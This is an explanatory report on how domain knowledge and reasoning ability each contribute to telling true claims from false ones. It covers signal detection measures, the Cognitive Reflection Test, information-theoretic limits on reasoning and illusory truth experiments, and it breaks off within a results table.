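# Domain knowledge and reasoning ability as sources of truth discernment

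## What truth discernment is and how knowledge and thinking are measured

Truth discernment is how well a person separates true claims from false ones, as distinct from a general tendency to believe or to doubt. Most readers can reject the false statement "The fastest land animal is the leopard" because they remember the cheetah. Few can reject "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield", which is also false, however long they think about it. Garfield was a president from roughly the right period, so the

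 statement looks plausible to anyone who doesn't already know that the answer is Chester Arthur. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, used both statements in an experiment on whether repetition makes false claims more believable. The experiment included some facts that many people know and others that hardly anyone does. In an earlier sample used to grade the questions, 58% of people on average recalled the easy facts and 1% recalled the hard ones.

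People who judge claims accurately may do so because they think carefully, because they already know something relevant, or both. An observer who sees only the answer "false" can't tell which. The two also depend on each other. Someone who remembers that Grover Cleveland was the twenty-second president, and that Arthur came just before him, can reason from those two facts that the Garfield statement is wrong. To find out how much each source contributes, researchers have to measure discernment, thinking and knowledge separately, and all three are harder to measure accurately than they seem.

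### Discernment and bias

A reader who calls the Garfield statement false is right, but perhaps only because she doubts everything. In that case, she would also have rejected the true statement "The twenty-first U.S. president was Arthur". Her tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the claim is her response bias. A score that counts only the falsehoods she caught doesn't separate this bias from her discernment.

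Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how well people pick out signals from noise, measures discernment and bias separately. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues apply it to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. In this model, every claim seems more or less believable to a reader. The believability of true claims forms a bell curve, and that of false claims forms another, which usually sits lower on the scale and overlaps with the first. The reader picks a cut-off and answers "true" to anything above it. Discernment is the distance between the two curves, and bias is where the reader puts the cut-off.

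Two proportions are enough to estimate both. Hits are the share of true claims that the reader calls true, and false alarms are the share of false claims that the reader calls true. Then:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about +0.52, z(30%) is about −0.52 and z(15%) is about −1.04. A d' of zero means the reader can't tell true from false at all. A positive c means the reader leans towards answering "false", and a negative c means they lean towards "true".

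A reader who calls 70% of true claims and 30% of false claims true has a d' of 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05, and a c of zero. A second reader who calls 50% of true claims and 15% of false claims true has nearly the same d', 1.04, but a c of +0.52. The table adds a third reader, the mirror image of the second, and assumes equal numbers of true and false claims.

| Reader | True claims called true | False claims called true | Answers correct | d' | c |
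|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Doubting | 50% | 15% | 67.5% | 1.04 | +0.52 |
| Trusting | 85% | 50% | 67.5% | 1.04 | −0.52 |

All three readers are about equally good at telling true claims from false ones. But an experimenter who showed them only false claims would find that the doubting reader caught 85% of them and the trusting reader 50%, and would probably conclude that the doubter was a much better judge. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate, a common shortcut, also gives them different scores, with 40 points for the first reader and 35 for the other two.

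The method usually assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which may not be true of real judgments. The formula also fails when someone calls every true claim true, because z(100%) is infinite. One standard fix replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of true claims, so twenty out of twenty counts as 97.5%.

This arithmetic seems to matter in practice. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgments of news headlines by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. People got about 68% right and on average leaned toward neither "true" nor "false", though individual experiments leaned one way or the other. The typical participant was therefore close to the even-handed reader in the table. More educated participants were more inclined to call a headline true, but there was no credible evidence that they were better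 at telling true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues also describe a finding by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham that an apparent improvement in detecting falsehoods after training against misinformation was in fact a greater readiness to answer "false".

A bias isn't necessarily a fault. Brashier and Marsh (2020) report in *Judging Truth* that people in their own trivia experiments leaned slightly towards "true" when they met an ambiguous claim for the first time. They think this is a reasonable starting point, because most of what people hear in daily life is true. It causes more errors when more of the claims they meet are false. The bias can also vary from claim to claim. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat the readiness to accept claims that suit one's own views as a separate factor from discernment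 and the overall threshold.

### Measuring how people think

Analytic thinking, or reflection, means examining a first impression before accepting it. It is usually measured with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of problems whose tempting first answer is wrong. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test with three items. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

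The ball costs five cents. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the pair would then cost $1.20 instead of $1.10. Frederick had good reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who end up with the right one. When respondents changed their answers on paper, they crossed out ten and wrote five, never the reverse. People who answered ten cents also guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who solved it guessed 62%. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them students, 17% got all three items on the test right and 33% got none.

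Frederick described the Cognitive Reflection Test as a measure of the "ability or disposition" to resist the first answer, so people who score low may be unable to do the algebra, or may be able to do it easily but not have checked their answer. This matters for truth discernment because a reminder to slow down might help people who didn't check but should do little for those who can't do the algebra.

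Some critics held that the CRT was only a mathematics test. Two of them, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, joined Frederick and others to test this. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), they gave 4,407 people eight CRT items and eight mathematics problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. Scores on the two tests were closely correlated (0.75). The mathematics test better predicted plain arithmetic skill, but the CRT better predicted everything else in the study, including performance on trick questions with little or no mathematics.

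Meyer and colleagues then showed participants which answers they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 correct out of eight to 3.9. Participants who fixed an answer once they knew it was wrong presumably had the ability but lacked the habit of checking. If so, the missing habit explains a bit more than one error in five. Participants did not fix most of their errors, which suggests that ability limits CRT scores a good deal, though some people may not have bothered to check the second time either.

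Second-chance scores correlated more strongly with arithmetic skill and less strongly with non-mathematical reflection than first-attempt scores did, as one would expect if the first attempt measures the habit of checking. But second-chance scores predicted beliefs about evolution, religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense as well as first-attempt scores did, and this is the part of the study closest to judging whether claims are true. Other analyses in the same paper do tie those beliefs to reflection more than to mathematics. Still, a correlation between the CRT and truth discernment doesn't by itself show that the disposition to reflect explains the link.

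Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, also point out that many people have now seen the original items, and that a three-item test is unreliable. They cite a correlation of only 0.18 between time spent on the items and correct answers, which is weak if the score is meant to reflect stopping to think. Newer versions are longer or less numerical. For example, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used a four-item form with little arithmetic.

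The other common measure, need for cognition, is a self-reported liking for effortful thinking and involves no problems to solve. Respondents read statements about themselves, such as one saying that abstract thinking appeals to them, and rate how well each one fits. In *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) describe how the scale was shortened from 34 items to 18, and then shorten it to six. The scale's original developers had kept the items that best separated university teachers from assembly-line workers, on the assumption that the teachers enjoyed thinking more.

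The need for cognition scale comes closer than the CRT to measuring disposition alone, but it relies on self-report. The two measures overlap only modestly, with Frederick finding a correlation of 0.22. He also noted, from earlier research, that people with a high need for cognition do better on trivia tests and know more in general. This makes sense, since people who like thinking tend to read and remember more. A thinking measure can therefore predict truth discernment partly through knowledge, and a study that doesn't test what its participants know can't detect this.

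### Measuring what people know

Domain knowledge means knowing the facts and methods of a claim's field. The straightforward way to measure it is a test with right and wrong answers. Brashier and colleagues tested participants on the facts that the study's false statements contradicted. When asked to name the fastest land animal, participants could choose the cheetah, the leopard or "don't know", and the last option reduced lucky guesses.

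That design is right for testing whether people use a fact they have, but it would come close to measuring the same thing twice if it were used to test whether knowledge of a field makes someone a better judge of claims in it. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, describe an example of this problem. An earlier study had found that opponents of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine knew little about autism, but its knowledge test included a question on the discredited link between that vaccine and autism. Anyone who believed in the link would get the question wrong and oppose the vaccine, so the test itself produced some of the correlation.

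Many researchers ask people how much they know instead of testing them. *Environment-Specific vs. General Knowledge and Their Role in Pro-environmental Behavior* objects that such ratings measure how much people think they know. In climate change research, at least, testing is the norm. *Measuring climate knowledge*, a review of quantitative studies, counted 66 that used only tests, 23 that combined tests with self-ratings and three that used only self-ratings.

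How closely people's ratings of their own knowledge match their test results depends on the subject and the question. In a British survey, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found a moderate correlation of 0.47 between people's self-rated understanding of science and their tested knowledge. A Covid quiz that McIntosh and colleagues discuss found no connection between the two. Its 2,043 participants, all hospital visitors, rated their own knowledge at close to seven out of ten on average, whether they scored in the bottom quarter (about 35% right) or the top quarter (about 55%).

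Subtracting the test score from the self-rating can mislead as a measure of overconfidence. Everybody in the quiz rated themselves near seven out of ten, so the people who knew least would look the most overconfident even if nobody had any insight into their own knowledge. But when asked about each answer separately, the people who knew least were also much less certain.

Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of knowledge. Some people claim familiarity with things they could not possibly know, and Brashier and Marsh note that this overclaiming is associated with belief in fake news. Because self-ratings can partly reflect overclaiming, a researcher who relies on them might wrongly conclude that knowledge does not help discernment, or even harms it.

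Knowing a field is also different from knowing whom to trust about it. A reader with no idea who followed Garfield can still reject the false statement if it comes from a website she knows to be careless, or accept a correction from a historian. Brashier and Marsh distinguish stored facts from memories of where a claim came from. Readers can use either to detect a falsehood, but knowing how often a source is right doesn't show them whether a particular claim is one of its mistakes. Knowledge about sources is also hard to acquire and retain. People judge sources by such things as whether a text contains citations or how easily they can pronounce a stranger's name, and they often remember a claim but forget where they heard it.

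For a person outside a field, nearly every claim in it resembles the claim about Garfield. Careful thinking can close much of the gap between outsiders and experts if discernment comes mainly from reasoning, but it may help very little if discernment comes mainly from knowledge, since good arguments for the right and wrong answers can look the same to someone who can't check the facts. Patients listening to two specialists are in this position, as are people who ask an AI system technical questions because they don't know the field.

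## How thinking and stored knowledge combine in one judgment

Someone who learned at school that the cheetah is the fastest land animal can still accept the claim that the leopard is. To reject the claim, she has to form a first impression, notice that it may be wrong, search her memory, compare what she finds with the claim, and then decide to override the impression rather than keep it. These steps overlap in practice, and a person who knows the subject well may go through them in an instant. But each step can fail separately, in some cases because the person doesn't think about the claim and in others because she lacks the relevant knowledge.

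### From first impression to verdict

Forming a first impression of whether a claim is true takes almost no effort. Brashier and Marsh trace this impression partly to people's experience that most claims are true, and partly to feelings, especially the feeling that a claim is easy to take in. People judge a statement to be truer when it is printed in high contrast, or spoken by a native speaker rather than someone with a foreign accent. They are also more likely to accept that Persia had the first windmills if they see a photograph of a windmill, although the photograph is no evidence of that.

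How easy a claim feels is a decent guide to its truth most of the time. People hear that the capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires more often than they hear any particular wrong answer, so the true answer usually feels more familiar. The feeling is a bad guide when somebody else controls it. Evans and Stanovich (2013) call an environment "hostile" to quick judgment if other people have worked out which cues trigger it and arrange those cues for their own benefit, as advertisers do.

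Next, the reader has to notice a possible problem. Brashier and Marsh suggest that people search their memories when a claim feels hard to process. If so, a smoothly worded falsehood may never prompt a search. Stored knowledge can also reveal a conflict without the reader deciding to look for one, as when the word "fastest" brings "cheetah" to mind.

When she does search, she needs to find the right fact and compare it closely enough with the claim. People tend to settle for a partial match. For example, they overlook the mistake in a story that gives St. Petersburg as Russia's capital. The leopard claim is similarly tempting because a leopard is also a big spotted cat.

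The last step, overriding the impression, takes attention. Brashier and Marsh describe an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which participants learned supposed translations of Hopi words, such as that a "monishna" is a star. A label after each translation marked it as true or false, and a tone sometimes interrupted participants just after the label. The interruptions led them to remember false translations as true, but not true ones as false. Participants had just seen the right answer but lacked the undisturbed attention they needed to undo their first acceptance.

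### Lack of effort and lack of material

Evans and Stanovich are the best-known defenders of dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 processes run automatically and supply a default answer. Type 2 processes are deliberate and depend on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The default stands unless Type 2 thinking overrides it. In Stanovich's version, a person's thinking dispositions determine whether she starts an override, and her mental ability determines whether she can sustain it. The Cognitive Reflection Test has trouble separating these dispositions from mental ability.

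A person who overrides a default answer also needs a better one to replace it. *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (Stanovich, 2020) uses the cognitive scientist David Perkins's term "mindware" for the learned facts and rules people use to work out that better answer. The fact about the cheetah is mindware, and so are long division and the rules of probability. Mindware is therefore broader than domain knowledge, and someone new to a field may still have mindware that applies to some of its claims.

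A person who lacks the relevant mindware has to go with her first impression. Being good at suppressing first impressions doesn't help her, because she has nothing to replace them with. An observer can't blame her for missing a conflict either, because nothing she knows conflicts with the claim.

Stanovich places mindware on a continuum from absent to automatic, and the cause of an error depends on where the mindware falls on it. He had reasoning problems in mind, but the continuum also fits factual claims. The table applies it to the leopard example.

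| Reader's knowledge of the cheetah | What happens when she reads the leopard claim | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, or too faint to recall | Nothing conflicts with her first impression, and she keeps it | Learning the fact |
| Learned, but she doesn't think of it | She could reject the claim but notices no conflict | A prompt to check |
| Learned, and it comes to mind weakly | She has a doubt but lets it go | More persistence, or firmer knowledge |
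| Learned well | She has a doubt and rejects the claim | No help needed |
| Automatic | "Cheetah" is her first impression | No help needed |

The reader who doesn't think of the cheetah makes an error of effort, and the reader who drops her doubt does too, at least in part. Stanovich illustrates the difference between them with a well-known problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People must judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew this, but he reported that a voice in his head kept insisting that Linda couldn't just be a bank teller. Most people who get the problem wrong probably choose the answer that fits the description without feeling any such struggle.

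People can also make some effort and still think lazily. Stanovich describes people who think deliberately, but only about the first possibility that comes to mind. A reader makes this mistake by spending a minute thinking of reasons why a leopard would be fast without asking which other animals are fast.

Trying harder would not have helped the reader who never learned about the cheetah. Stanovich gives the example of people with severe gambling problems. Several studies found that they knew too little about probability, which they would not learn from being told to think before betting.

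The two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in the middle of the continuum, where a rule is only partly learned. The less firmly someone has learned a rule, the harder it is to retrieve and the more effort it takes to act on. Stanovich says it is extremely difficult to analyze knowledge and processing separately in these problems. When a reader drops a faint doubt about the leopard, one observer might call her careless and another might say she only half knew the fact, and both would be partly right.

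Knowledge can also shape a judgment before any deliberation begins. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions? (2018)* reports an experiment on problems in which statistics or logic supported one answer and ordinary beliefs supported another. Participants with high mental capacity did better when asked to judge by the statistics or logic than when asked to judge by belief, even under a short deadline. The statistics interfered with their judgments of belief. So a person who answers quickly and correctly may have learned the material long ago, and her speed doesn't show that she failed to think.

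The more detailed parts of Stanovich's account have less support. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, tested 196 people to see whether those who have learned a rule well enough to apply it automatically are better at noticing when a tempting answer breaks it. He measured how automatic the rules were with problems that had no tempting answer, giving participants five or seven seconds for each while they also had to remember a pattern of dots. People who did well on these problems did somewhat better on problems of the same kind that had a tempting answer, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. However, they were no better at noticing the conflict, which he judged by slower answers and lower confidence, on all but one of his measures.

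Burič's result counts against the idea that practice improves judgment by making conflicts easier to notice. But he measured noticing from the tempting problems that people got wrong, so his test provides the least information about people who knew the rule well enough to get them right. The result also doesn't affect the simpler claim that someone who has never learned a rule can't use it to correct an impression.

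### What thinking alone cannot add

Information theory expresses this simpler claim mathematically. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, a person who knows nothing more about it has one bit of uncertainty. The information in a message is how much it reduces that uncertainty. For example, the even-handed reader in the earlier table is right 70% of the time, so learning her verdict removes only about 0.12 of that bit.

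The data-processing inequality sets a limit on what anyone can get out of a message by working on it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it as follows:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here Y is the fact in question, X is the message, and t is anything a person or machine might do to the message. I is mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Rereading a message, summarizing it or thinking it over can preserve or lose the message's information about Y, but can't add any.

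A reader also has a memory, M, which belongs on both sides:

I(t(X, M); Y) ≤ I(X, M; Y)

A reader may need both the message and her memory to judge whether a claim is true. She can't tell from the sentence "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield" alone, and remembering that Arthur was the twenty-first president doesn't help until she knows which name the sentence gives. With both, she can tell that the sentence is false. If she has no relevant memory and the wording gives no clue, then over many such claims, half of them true, she will be right about half the time, whether she spends a second or an hour on each.

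The claim that 2,047 is prime, meaning that its only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself, looks plausible because the number is odd and not divisible by 3, 5, 7 or 11. A reader who has never thought about 2,047 can still discover by reasoning that the claim is false. If she tries the prime numbers in order, she will find that the ninth, 23, divides it, since 23 × 89 = 2,047.

The inequality still holds, because the number alone determines the answer. The message contained the whole bit from the start, but she couldn't see it directly. Mutual information doesn't account for this difficulty, because it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Such an observer would see at once that 2,047 is not prime.

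Xu and colleagues therefore define a measure for observers with limited powers, which they call predictive V-information, or usable information:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of prediction methods the observer can use. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average surprise she can achieve when predicting Y with those methods and without the message, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest she can achieve with the message. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, so a confident wrong prediction gives high surprise. If V includes every possible method, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information.

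Their main example is an encrypted message. In principle it contains all the information in the plain text, since unlimited computation could break the code, but a human reader can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. Similarly, someone who judges whether a number is prime by its looks learns almost nothing from "2,047", but "23 × 89" shows her that it isn't prime.

On this measure, computation can create information, and Xu and colleagues write that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist (2024)*, a paper on testing datasets, describes the same gain more cautiously, saying that computation makes existing information easier to use but doesn't create any. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call it an apparent paradox that mathematicians derive new knowledge by reasoning from axioms when classical theory seems to rule out gaining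 information by a fixed procedure. They also resolve it by measuring what an observer with limited computing power can extract.

The disagreement is mostly about which quantity to call "information", and settling it doesn't help with the Garfield example. Xu and colleagues show that when a message and a fact are statistically independent, the usable information is also zero, whatever methods the observer has. Computation can make information usable if the reader has it, but a reader who doesn't know the presidents lacks the information needed here.

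Even judging the claim about the prime number required some stored knowledge. The reader had to know what a prime is and how to divide, and someone who had learned neither would have been as unable to judge it as she was to judge the claim about Garfield. But nearly everyone has learned arithmetic, and a few of its rules can be used to check an unlimited number of claims, while a list of presidents helps only with claims about presidents.

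Technical arguments often mix claims that readers can check by reasoning with claims that require domain knowledge. Suppose an adviser says that a drug's dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that a patient weighing 70 kilograms therefore needs 3,500 milligrams. Anyone who can multiply will find that the answer should be 350. But if the adviser multiplies correctly and the right dose is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, the reader would have to know something about the drug to catch the mistake.

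### A model in which thinking and knowledge multiply

In a simple model of how this affects accuracy, a reader sees arguments, half for true claims and half for false ones, and has to accept or reject each claim. The model is this report's own illustration, and only two of its numbers come from measurements.

- pF is the share of arguments for false claims that contain a false statement, and pT is the share of arguments for true claims that do.
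- r is the probability that the reader checks an argument. If she doesn't check, she guesses and is right half the time.
- k is the probability that, when she checks an argument with a false statement in it, she flags it.
- f is the probability that, when she checks an argument with no false statement in it, she flags it anyway.

She rejects the claim if she has flagged the argument, and otherwise accepts it.

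When she checks an argument for a false claim, she flags it with probability f + (k − f)pF, and is right to do so. When she checks an argument for a true claim, she flags it with probability f + (k − f)pT, and is wrong to do so. Her accuracy when she checks is therefore the average of f + (k − f)pF and 1 − f − (k − f)pT, which comes to 1/2 + (k − f)(pF − pT)/2. Her guesses are right half the time, so over all the arguments:

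accuracy = 1/2 + r(k − f)(pF − pT)/2

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reported on AI systems that argued for assigned answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Conversations contained false statements 94% of the time when the assigned answer was false and 7% of the time when it was true, so the model sets pF to 0.94 and pT to 0.07. Suppose the reader flags 60% of the arguments that contain a false statement and 10% of those that don't. Her accuracy is then about 72% if she checks everything and about 61% if she checks half. The table keeps f at 0.1 and varies k.

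| k | Checks half the arguments (r = 0.5) | Checks every argument (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 85% |

A reader who checks everything instead of half gains about 17 percentage points when k is 0.9, 11 when k is 0.6, 4 when k is 0.3, and none when k equals f. Likewise, a reader who never checks gets no benefit from what she knows. How much thinking or knowledge contributes to truth discernment therefore depends on how much of the other a person has.

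The knowledge term is k − f because k alone would be misleading. A suspicious reader who flags 60% of all arguments, sound or not, catches as many false statements as the reader in the example, but her accuracy is 50% because she has a response bias and no discernment. The reader in the example has some discernment and some response bias. When she checks everything, she accepts 86.5% of the true claims and 43% of the false ones, which gives a d' of about 1.28 and a clear bias towards "true", because she accepts whatever she can't fault.

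The formula has a third factor, pF − pT, which doesn't depend on the reader. An adviser can argue for a false conclusion with carefully chosen true statements. If all advisers did this, pF would fall to around pT, and even an expert at spotting false statements would do little better than chance. To do better, she would have to notice what the argument left out, which takes a different and probably deeper kind of knowledge.

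### What the model leaves out

The model covers only false statements, but an argument can also contradict itself or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a novice can sometimes see this. Jones and colleagues had AI systems defend false answers, one of which was that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five. The right answer is day nine, one doubling before day ten, and working that out takes no knowledge of baking. So k can be higher than f for someone with no domain knowledge, and the 50% row in the table applies only to arguments without such reasoning errors.

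People aren't very good at finding faulty steps, though. Evans and Stanovich report three experiments in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 56% when it was unbelievable. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. Participants therefore accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. One of the invalid arguments has the premises that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

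These arguments were about everyday things such as dogs, vitamins and cigarettes, about which participants already had opinions. A newcomer to a technical field often has no opinion about the conclusion, so prior belief may sway her less. But she also can't recognize when a conclusion is absurd and suspect a mistake earlier in the argument.

Stored knowledge can also be wrong. Brashier and Marsh mention that most people believe a camel's hump stores water, when it stores fat. A reader who believes this will flag a correct explanation and pass an incorrect one, so her f is higher than her k on this subject. With k at 0.2 and f at 0.4, her accuracy falls from about 46% if she checks half the arguments to 41% if she checks them all, so thinking more carefully makes her less accurate. Stanovich calls such false beliefs "contaminated mindware", and Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), in *Analytic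 Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, apply the term to conspiracy theories. Someone with contaminated mindware may seem thoughtful and knowledgeable, and a self-rating of knowledge would not reveal the false beliefs.

The model also treats checking and knowledge as independent, but they probably aren't. In Stanovich's account, a reader often starts to check because something she knows clashes with the claim. If so, learning more about a subject raises r as well as k − f, and the benefit of knowledge is larger than the table suggests.

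Another simplification is that the reader has to accept or reject every claim. In life she can often decline to answer. A person who thinks carefully about Garfield may realize that she doesn't know who the twenty-first president was, and then look it up or leave the question open. Reflection has kept her from acting on a guess, even though it hasn't shown her whether the claim is true.

The reader in the model is also trying to find out what is true, but people sometimes reason to defend what they already believe. A reader who does this may check an unwelcome argument line by line until she finds something to object to, and accept a welcome one with little scrutiny. She checks a lot, but much of that checking leads her to find fault with sound arguments, so her f rises along with her r.

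## When people know better and still believe a false claim

People can also accept a false claim even when they know enough to reject it and have no wish to defend it. Students who can pick the cheetah as the fastest land animal on a quiz are slightly more willing to accept that the leopard is the fastest if they have read that claim once before. Psychologists call this knowledge neglect, which means that a person has the relevant fact in memory but fails to use it when judging a claim that contradicts it.

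### Why a repeated claim feels truer

Most of the evidence comes from research on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement truer because they have seen or heard it before. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements and do a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The experimenters rotate which statements appear twice, so any difference in ratings must come from the repetition.

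*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature. The effect is small, but it appears for both true and false statements.

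The usual explanation is that people read a sentence more easily the second time and take that feeling of ease as a sign of truth. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice this feeling more readily than its cause. Rhyme may work in a similar way. Brashier (2018), in *Heuristics for Truth Across the Lifespan*, cites a finding that people judge "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to be more accurate than the same saying with "unmasks" in place of "reveals".

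Repetition may do more than make a claim easier to read. Ye and colleagues describe a rival account in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, making the claim seem more coherent. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, note that other ways of making statements easier to read, such as printing them in higher contrast, have given mixed results.

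*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes people more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. One report then makes a claim 80% likely to be true, and a second report that agrees raises this to about 94%. In the laboratory, the second showing adds no such evidence, because the experimenter chose to show the statement twice.

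### Repeating claims that people could have refuted

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement made participants believe it more, even when they could identify the correct version on a multiple-choice test at the end of the experiment. The experiment used true and false statements about both well-known and obscure facts. Repetition also raised belief when the researchers estimated participants' knowledge from published figures on how many people know each fact. Researchers had previously assumed that repetition affected only people who didn't know the answer, so repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" would not sway someone who knew about the Pacific.

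To find out how this happens, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of a single judgment. Each has three probabilities. K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that she goes by the feeling of ease and answers "true", and G is the chance that she answers "true" when she guesses. In the knowledge-first model she searches her memory, and ease affects her only if the search fails. In the ease-first model she searches her memory only if she hasn't already gone by ease. Her chance of calling a false claim true is then:

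Knowledge first: (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

Ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

The formulas give the same result when she knows nothing about a claim, because K is then zero, but different results when she knows the claim well. The table uses invented values, with K at 0.8, G at 0.5, and F assumed to rise from 0 to 0.2 with repetition.

| | New claims | Repeated claims, knowledge first | Repeated claims, ease first |
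|---|---|---|---|
| True claims called true | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| False claims called true | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| Difference in percentage points | 80 | 80 | 64 |

In the model that better fitted the data of Fazio and colleagues, people consider how easy a claim is to process before they consult their knowledge. Repetition then damages their truth discernment, because they sometimes answer before consulting what they know. If they consulted their knowledge first, repetition would only add a response bias towards "true" on claims they couldn't settle.

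Shechter and Klauer (2025) dispute that result in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*. They argue that the original comparison put the knowledge-first model at a disadvantage by assuming that people retrieve a fact as easily when they read a falsehood as when they read the truth. But a true sentence is a better reminder of the stored fact because it resembles it more closely. Once Shechter and Klauer allowed for this, the two models did about equally well on seven earlier data sets.

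They then ran two experiments to distinguish between the models. In one, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and blatant falsehoods. Repetition increased belief in all three, by 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17 standard deviations respectively, and only the knowledge-first model fitted the data. In the other, 126 German students saw a hint before each statement. Helpful hints, such as "helicopters need fuel and gliders don't", made their judgments much more accurate but left the repetition effect about the same size. Neither model fitted those data well, though the knowledge-first model came closer.

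Schmidt and Heck ran three further experiments in which they varied the share of true statements. Their results favour the idea that repetition lowers discernment. But the results could reflect only a response bias if people retrieve knowledge less easily for false statements than for true ones, as Shechter and Klauer propose.

So the order of the steps is unsettled, and "knowing better" may be too generous a description of some participants. Shechter and Klauer point out that the quiz shows the right and wrong answers side by side, while the experiment shows only the false claim. Somebody may recognise "cheetah" on the quiz without having thought of it while reading about the leopard. These participants still failed to use a fact they had in memory, but the difference between the tasks suggests that many never thought of the fact, rather than thinking of it and overruling it.

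How well people know the fact also seems to matter. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that repetition usually has a larger effect on ambiguous statements than on very plausible or implausible ones.

### Asking whether a claim is true on first meeting it

If participants neglect what they know because they don't search for it, prompting them to search should help, but only when they know something relevant. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh tested this in the study that used the leopard and Garfield statements. The study is especially useful because it varied both attention to accuracy and knowledge. In four experiments, participants first rated each statement for either interest or truth. An instruction to rate a claim's truth when first seeing it is called an accuracy focus. All participants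 then judged the truth of the old statements mixed with new ones.

The first experiment, with 103 online workers, used only falsehoods that contradicted fairly well-known facts. Participants rated truth on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Those who had first rated how interesting the statements were gave repeated falsehoods an average of 2.85 and new ones 2.69. Those who had first rated how true the statements were gave averages of 2.69 and 2.74, with no reliable difference between them. However, this second group had also spent longer on each statement (5.6 seconds against 4.1), and rating truth first might have made them suspicious of every statement.

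In the second experiment, with 99 students at Duke University, Brashier and colleagues therefore added facts that hardly anyone knows. Extra time or general suspicion should help people judge those claims too, but retrieved knowledge should not. At the end, participants answered only "true" or "false".

The third experiment, with 68 students, used the six-point scale again and added the multiple-choice check, so the researchers could sort the claims into known and unknown for each student. Students got 44% of the questions right and 8% wrong, and answered "don't know" to the rest. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 89 students and put two days between the first ratings and the final judgments.

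For false claims, the table gives the share called true in Experiment 2 and the average ratings in Experiments 3 and 4.

| Experiment and first task | Known, new | Known, repeated | Unknown, new | Unknown, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, interest | 46% | 56% | 55% | 67% |
| 2, truth | 46% | 43% | 51% | 56% |
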